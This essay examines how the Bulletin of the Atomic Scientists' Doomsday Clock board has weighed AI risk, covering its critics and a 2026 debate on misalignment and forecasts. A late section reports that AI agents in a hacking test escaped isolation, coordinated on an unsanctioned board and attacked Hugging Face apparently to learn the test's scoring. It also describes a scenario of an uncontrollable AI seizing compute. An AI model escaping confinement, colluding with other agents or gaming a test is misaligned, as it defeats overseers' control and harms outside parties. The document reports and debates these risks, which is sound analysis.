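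The board was fairly hopeful about regulation in both years. It welcomed the European Union's AI legislation and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In 2024 it also cited the Bletchley Declaration on AI, endorsed by 28 countries, and a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, endorsed by 51. The board thought governments should first agree on particular areas to regulate, such as military uses or biotechnology, and then negotiate the rules for each.

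### The statement of January 2026

In January 2026 the board gave one overall reason for moving the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, a "failure of leadership". It wrote that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive and nationalistic, which was undermining the cooperation needed to reduce several dangers. It listed climate change, nuclear war and misused biotechnology, along with "the potential threat of artificial intelligence, and other apocalyptic dangers". Taken literally, this wording makes AI an apocalyptic danger, and the next sentence refers back to "these existential risks". But AI is the only item the board called "potential", so it seems to have included AI without fully committing to the 'apocalyptic' label.

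In the rest of the main statement, the board warned that AI could help people design pathogens against which humans have no effective defense. It objected that the United States, Russia and China were building AI into their defense sectors despite the dangers. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking Biden's order, a move it saw as a "dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". It also expected AI to spread false information faster, making it harder to hold the fact-based discussions that nuclear war, pandemics and climate change require.

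The longer section on disruptive technologies covers the same dangers, sometimes more cautiously. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributed the concern about pathogens to "some researchers". It called military uses of AI in logistics and planning "relatively benign" but said that its use in command and control could be "problematic", especially in decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. It said that keeping a human involved would not be enough if that person depended too heavily on "black-box systems", whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The board also noted that the European law had come into force, but that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken parts of it. As an example of corrupted information, it cited President Trump's distribution of AI-generated videos about the "medbed", a supposed medical device from a conspiracy theory.

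Neither the main statement nor this section mentions superintelligence or an AI system that humans can no longer control. The warning about black boxes comes closest, but it concerns people who trust a tool too much, and they could presumably stop using it. The accompanying section on nuclear risk mentions AI only in passing, listing military AI among the fields in which the great powers are racing.

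This was a retreat from the two previous years. In 2024 and 2025 the board said that some experts feared an existential threat from AI itself, and explained why it was unconvinced. In 2026 it referred only to "significant public debate" about AI's "potential risks", which it connected with the sophistication of language models and their tendency to make things up. It did not mention that part of the debate is about extinction.

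The board may have dropped the question to save space, because its members could not agree on an answer, or because it had nothing to add. Parts of the section are almost unchanged from the year before. In both years, the board wrote that the head of US Strategic Command had "recently" made the same remark about AI in nuclear decision support. This repetition suggests that the board's position was stable, but it is weak evidence that anyone had reconsidered the question.

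Its view of regulation, however, had changed completely. The board had counted Biden's order as an encouraging sign in 2024 and 2025, and now complained about its revocation. The remedies had also become more prominent. Two of the four recommendations in the main statement involve AI. One calls for cooperation to reduce the chance that anyone uses it to create biological threats, and the other for talks among the United States, Russia and China on guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. These are much more specific than the forums the board had wanted in 2016. None of the recommendations covers restoring domestic safety rules or countering AI-generated falsehoods, though the board had complained about both problems.

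### The case for treating AI as a threat multiplier

In 2020, 2021 and 2025, the board used the phrase "threat multiplier" for false information, which AI makes worse. It has not explicitly used the phrase for AI itself, but the phrase fairly describes how the board has usually treated AI, and it matches what Mecklin said about disruptive technologies in general in 2020.

The best argument for this approach is that people can accept it without agreeing about the future of AI. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years and someone who thinks it impossible can both want a human to control nuclear launches. This helps a board that has to agree on a text, and it would help rival governments even more if they had to agree on a treaty. Several of the mechanisms are also already visible, as armies are using AI to choose targets and politicians are distributing fake videos, so people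 don't need a theory of machine intelligence to see how a crisis could go wrong.

The approach also gives governments somewhere to start, because laboratories, weapons and command systems have owners and in many cases are already covered by laws or treaties. It avoids counting the same catastrophe twice, since a nuclear war that begins with an AI error would already be counted as a nuclear war. AI's effect can still be large under this approach, because a technology that substantially raises the chance of nuclear war could matter more than many dangers that are themselves catastrophic.

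However, the evidence is better for some mechanisms than for others. Military use is well documented, but the design of new pathogens is a forecast, and the board's wording varied from "threat" to the concern of "some researchers". Its claim about false information is plausible, but it did not estimate how much AI has impeded nuclear or climate policy. The approach also largely leaves out dangers that AI might create by itself, which is the main complaint of critics who think the Clock underrates the threat from AI.

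### Why AI has no measurable share of the Clock's movement

The board deliberates in private and does not publish weights for the different threats. The Clock's seconds are not units of risk. In 2017 the board moved the hand by only half a minute, partly because Trump had been in office for only a few days. In 2021 it thought the bad news might by itself justify a move toward midnight, but it left the Clock alone because of good news, including the election of a new American president. In 2025 it asked people to treat even a one-second move as a sign of extreme danger. A threat can therefore grow a lot in a year when the Clock stands still, as the threat from AI may have in 2023.

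Even complete minutes of the board's meetings might not settle the matter, because when threats multiply each other, there is no natural way to divide the total risk among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 percent, that hostility between governments doubles it, and that hasty reliance on AI doubles it again, to 4 percent. Removing either the hostility or the reliance on AI would lower the risk by two percentage points. Those two reductions add up to four points, but the two threats together raised the risk by only three.

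The dates put a rough limit on how much of the Clock's movement can be attributed to AI. The Clock stood at five minutes to midnight in January 2014, when Mecklin became editor, and at 85 seconds in January 2026, a change of 215 seconds. The first 210 seconds of that change came by January 2023, and the board explained those moves mainly by nuclear weapons, climate change, failing institutions and the war in Ukraine. The board cited AI as a factor only in the last five seconds, along with all the other dangers on its list.

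## Two objections to the Clock's treatment of AI

Some critics think the Doomsday Clock covers too much, and that counting AI and other dangers alongside nuclear war has made the setting meaningless. Others accept the wide coverage but think the board badly underrates AI.

### One hand for several dangers

The objection that the Clock covers too much is older than the board's interest in AI. Benedict told Mecklin in 2025 that some board members protested in 2007 that a wider Clock would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and that the Chicago Tribune agreed with them about adding climate change. Mecklin replied that board members were still arguing about this when he arrived in 2011, though the dispute was dying down. Neither of them mentioned AI in describing the dispute.

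The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* made the case in detail in January 2015, the day after the board moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. A nuclear war would presumably start at a definable moment, while climate change would bring a series of worsening consequences. The article quoted the journalist Josh Keating, who had asked, "When we hit climate midnight, how will we know it?" It also quoted Stephen Schwartz, who thought that adding climate change made it impossible to compare settings with those before 2007. Through the 1960s and 1970s the hand stood between seven and twelve minutes from midnight, despite near-disasters over Berlin, Cuba and the Yom Kippur War. The article does not mention AI.

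AI strengthens this argument. Researchers know roughly what a nuclear war would look like and have a fair idea of how warming works, but they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and whether it would be a sudden loss of control, a slow decline or a nuclear war involving a software error. A single hand also hides changes that cancel each other out, as it did in 2016 and 2021. Each danger added to the Clock also takes some attention from the nuclear warning it was designed to give.

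But few of the named critics make this point about AI. One article does list "rogue AI" alongside pandemics and global warming, and calls the Clock "a warning from a much simpler era". The user sammyo posted the passage on the discussion site MetaFilter, in *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?*. In *What the Doomsday Clock is really counting down to*, Bryan Walsh (2022) agreed that the number of man-made existential risks had "ballooned" but still considered nuclear war the most pressing.

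A reader's comment on SciTechDaily says that the psychologist Steven Pinker called the Clock a political stunt, but a comment is weak evidence of what he wrote. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes a passage in which he discusses warnings of technological disaster in general and complains that few writers consider the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom". He cited a 2013 survey in which most of the people who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. That fits the idea that constant warnings make people give up, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the attitude.

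Other critics object to the board's politics. UnHerd called the Clock "woefully inadequate" at separating itself from ideology, and The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) described the 85-second setting as close to a political performance. Both complaints would apply equally if the Clock ignored AI.

The physicist Lawrence Krauss is a more awkward critic for the Bulletin, because he used to chair its Board of Sponsors. The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* recounts that while he was chair, a journalist who thought the Clock was "an unscientific exercise in freaking people out" called him and wanted him to argue otherwise. By 2020 he was arguing in the Wall Street Journal that the Clock should stop. The Spectator quotes his view that the Bulletin could still be useful by "providing accurate information on technology and science".

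### What Mecklin and Benedict said in reply

Mecklin's fullest reply to critics is in his June 2026 interview with Salon. The interviewer said they had read that the Clock was gimmicky and arbitrary. Mecklin called it a metaphor and an expert judgment, and asked what else "reaches that many people and explains existential risk to them". Neither the question nor the answer mentioned AI.

Even a hostile writer can grant Mecklin that the Clock reaches a huge audience. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* called it an "amazingly successful public relations stunt" and listed headlines from CNN, the New York Times and others as evidence. But the Clock's reach does not show that the board's judgment is sound, and if the board has misjudged AI, a huge audience makes the mistake worse. It is also doubtful that the Clock explains much to most of that audience, since many of them probably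 see only the number of seconds.

His appeal to expertise is better, because it concerns the quality of the judgment. Members of the board know a great deal about warheads, pathogens or the climate. But a single Clock setting for all these threats requires weighing a possible AI catastrophe against a nuclear war, and it is much less clear that anyone is an expert at that.

Joseph Cirincione, a veteran nuclear policy expert, gave a more qualified defense in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). He feared that with the hand so near midnight "the metric loses its power", and wondered what a move of a few seconds could mean. He would still keep the Clock, because no attempt at a rival symbol had come close to its traction. One rival was a separate clock for AI by Michael Wade, a business school professor in Lausanne. A separate clock would at least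 avoid mixing different dangers, but Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* called Wade's clock one more copy of a "now stale metaphor".

Benedict answered the charge of dilution by saying that a concern with every kind of dangerous technology was "already in the DNA of the Bulletin", and that she had only raised it to the level of the Clock. This is a good defense of covering AI in the magazine but a weaker defense of including it in the Clock, because a magazine can give each danger its own article, while the Clock shows a single time for all of them. The founders had the same broad interests, yet the Clock they created measured only nuclear danger for its first sixty years.

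Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, has a better answer, though he gave it in a different argument. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that the Clock measures the risk to all of civilization, and that nuclear weapons were the first thing able to end civilization. On that definition the settings of 1953 and 2026 measure the same thing, although AI contributed nothing to the total in 1953.

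Holz has also been trying to write a "doomsday equation", and says that each danger looks manageable by itself but that even mild interactions between them change the result radically. If he is right, the dangers need to be judged together, because separate clocks would miss much of the risk. He admitted that the board has no such equation yet. It sets the Clock through "informed discussion and consensus", without mathematics, so the complaint that the exact setting is arbitrary still stands.

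### Shapira's case for putting AI first

Shapira agreed with Holz that humanity was closer to disaster than ever, but he complained that the 2026 statement left out what he considers the most likely cause, a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. People in the field call this misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Shapira put the chance of it by 2050 at about 50 percent. He gave nuclear war about a 20 percent chance of killing at least half of humanity by then, and climate change about a 1 percent chance.

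He argued that AI was "in a league of its own" because people would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. The world has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war each year and can try again the next, but a company that loses control of a superintelligence cannot take it back. The profit motive would normally get engineers to fix a dangerous product, he said, but that works only if they survive the first failure.

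Holz accepted more of this than the Clock statement suggests. Asked for his own probability that uncontrollable AI would arrive by 2050, he said 10 or perhaps 20 percent, with large uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Holz found many of his arguments "compelling". Shapira read out praise for Yudkowsky's book from Jon Wolfsthal, another board member, and Holz agreed that governments needed to act.

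Holz's figure of 10 to 20 percent is probably an upper limit on his estimate of extinction from runaway AI by 2050. He gave it in answer to a question from Shapira about losing control of a superintelligence. Shapira later restated it as a chance of "extincting everybody". Holz did not object, but he also said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen after a loss of control and would not claim that "then we're all doomed". His estimate for the end of civilization from every cause, over something like a century, peaked at 30 to 40 percent and perhaps ran up to 50.

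Holz conceded the main point about the statement. "We may not explicitly list it," he said of misalignment, but he called it one of the reasons the board describes AI as a growing concern. He thought it underlay the board's calls for regulation, then added that this was at least what he had in mind when he read the text, and offered to read it again. Shapira was right about this, since a reader could not learn from the 2026 statement that the board's chair puts the odds of a loss of control at one in ten or higher.

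Holz's other defense was that the board treats its dangers "all equally because they're all equally a concern". That is hard to reconcile with his description of nuclear risk as "much more present" and climate change as a grave concern "of a different nature". He seems to have meant that the board doesn't want anyone to dismiss a danger on its list.

The two men's disagreement about ranking was largely about nuclear weapons. Shapira suggested a yearly risk of nuclear war of "one percent or whatever", which compounds to about 21 percent by 2050. Holz called that very optimistic. He thought humanity had less than an even chance of surviving the Cold War, and he saw a three-way arms race starting just as the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired. With those views, he could take runaway AI seriously and still rank nuclear war first.

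### Can AI cause a catastrophe by itself?

Shapira thought control would be lost when a company built a system that could run for a long time without human input and had no working off switch. The system would spread like a virus and seize computing power. He compared it to the Morris worm, a 1980s program that disabled a large part of the early internet after its author made a mistake and could not call it back. Holz agreed that all of this was a concern, and also asked whether AI or the nuclear arsenal would be to blame for a war that a faulty AI system started. The board's 2024 example of ChatGPT and the launch button raises much the same question. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions, which experiments can't settle.

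The best new evidence on the rest comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Audrey Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, adds that none of them tried to notify a human. Tang writes that the agents were seeking the answers to the test, but METR thought their main motive was to learn how it was scored.

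The break-in shows that AI agents can get past their confinement, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. That makes the early steps of Shapira's story much easier to believe. The break-in does not show that the agents could have survived a determined effort to shut them down or physically hurt anyone. They were also taking a hacking test, so they had been set up to attack something.

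Researchers could learn more by giving capable systems repeated opportunities to copy themselves, acquire money and computing power, and resist shutdown, with outside evaluators watching. If the systems kept succeeding, it would be hard to maintain that AI is only a tool. If they failed, that would be reassuring only about the models tested. No safe experiment can check the final step, from a loss of control to the end of civilization.

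Evidence about misuse bears on a different question. A Lancet study covered by Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) named the malicious use of AI as a possible but unlikely cause of extinction this century. Slovic and Lin argue that present systems could help start a nuclear war. Both support putting AI on the Clock, but in both cases people still do the harm or make the fatal decision.

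### How soon?

Shapira thought superintelligence might be two years away and gave it roughly even odds of arriving within ten. Holz said it could take decades. The best forecasts since then favor Holz, though by less than they seem to. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

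These forecasts concern ability and do not estimate whether anyone would lose control. A median also gives little information about the early years. Someone whose median is 2050 may still see a real chance of 2035, and that chance matters a great deal if the disaster is irreversible. The panel answered in April and May, before the Hugging Face break-in, and AI has advanced quickly since.

Opinion was still divided in the fall of 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Tang. That same month, computer scientists at Northwestern and at Holz's university said in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026) that fears of an imminent threat were largely exaggerated. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that the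 debate had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing development. Individual estimates like these can't settle the question, but forecasts of nearer milestones can help if forecasters commit to dates and somebody checks which of them were right.

### Should the Clock wait for the experts to agree?

Even if everyone agreed on the risk, there would still be a dispute about what the Clock is for. In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, said of AI that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". Shapira played the clip and objected that a person who gives a disaster a 10 percent chance isn't convinced either, but should still sound the alarm. Holz answered that the board has to publish one number with a clear message. He said it tries to judge what has happened over the past year and avoid making too many predictions.

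The Bulletin's own history gives Shapira some support. Holz told him that in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb and owned very few, the founders were already warning of an arms race, more powerful bombs and a nuclear world war. But they were warning about a device that had already destroyed two cities, and they understood the physics. Nobody understands a future superintelligence nearly as well, and a board that sounded the alarm too early could lose its authority.

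Another concern is who will warn the public if the board does not. The day before the January announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. *Who do you believe about the end of the world?* (2026) considered the two warnings side by side. Holz said he was not sure that the people with the most to gain from a technology should decide how much risk is acceptable. His doubt is a good reason for an independent board to give its own view of runaway AI, even if only to say that its members disagree.

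Research could show whether people trust warnings less after a false alarm and whether governments ever act on the Clock, but the rest is a choice about values. Shapira's practical suggestion for avoiding that choice was to keep the Clock and publish a table translating its setting into probabilities. Holz loved the idea and said he was working on something like it. If the board also gave a range for each danger and noted how the dangers interact, it could report expert disagreement honestly and still warn about what a minority fears. This would also answer much of the complaint about mixing unlike dangers in one number.

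Holz has since become more emphatic in public. In September 2026 he called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), relaying an American interview. When the interviewer cited estimates of a 10 percent chance of extinction, he welcomed the fact that the world could finally discuss such risks. He had told Shapira that the board would probably become more specific about AI over time. Its next statement is due in January 2027.
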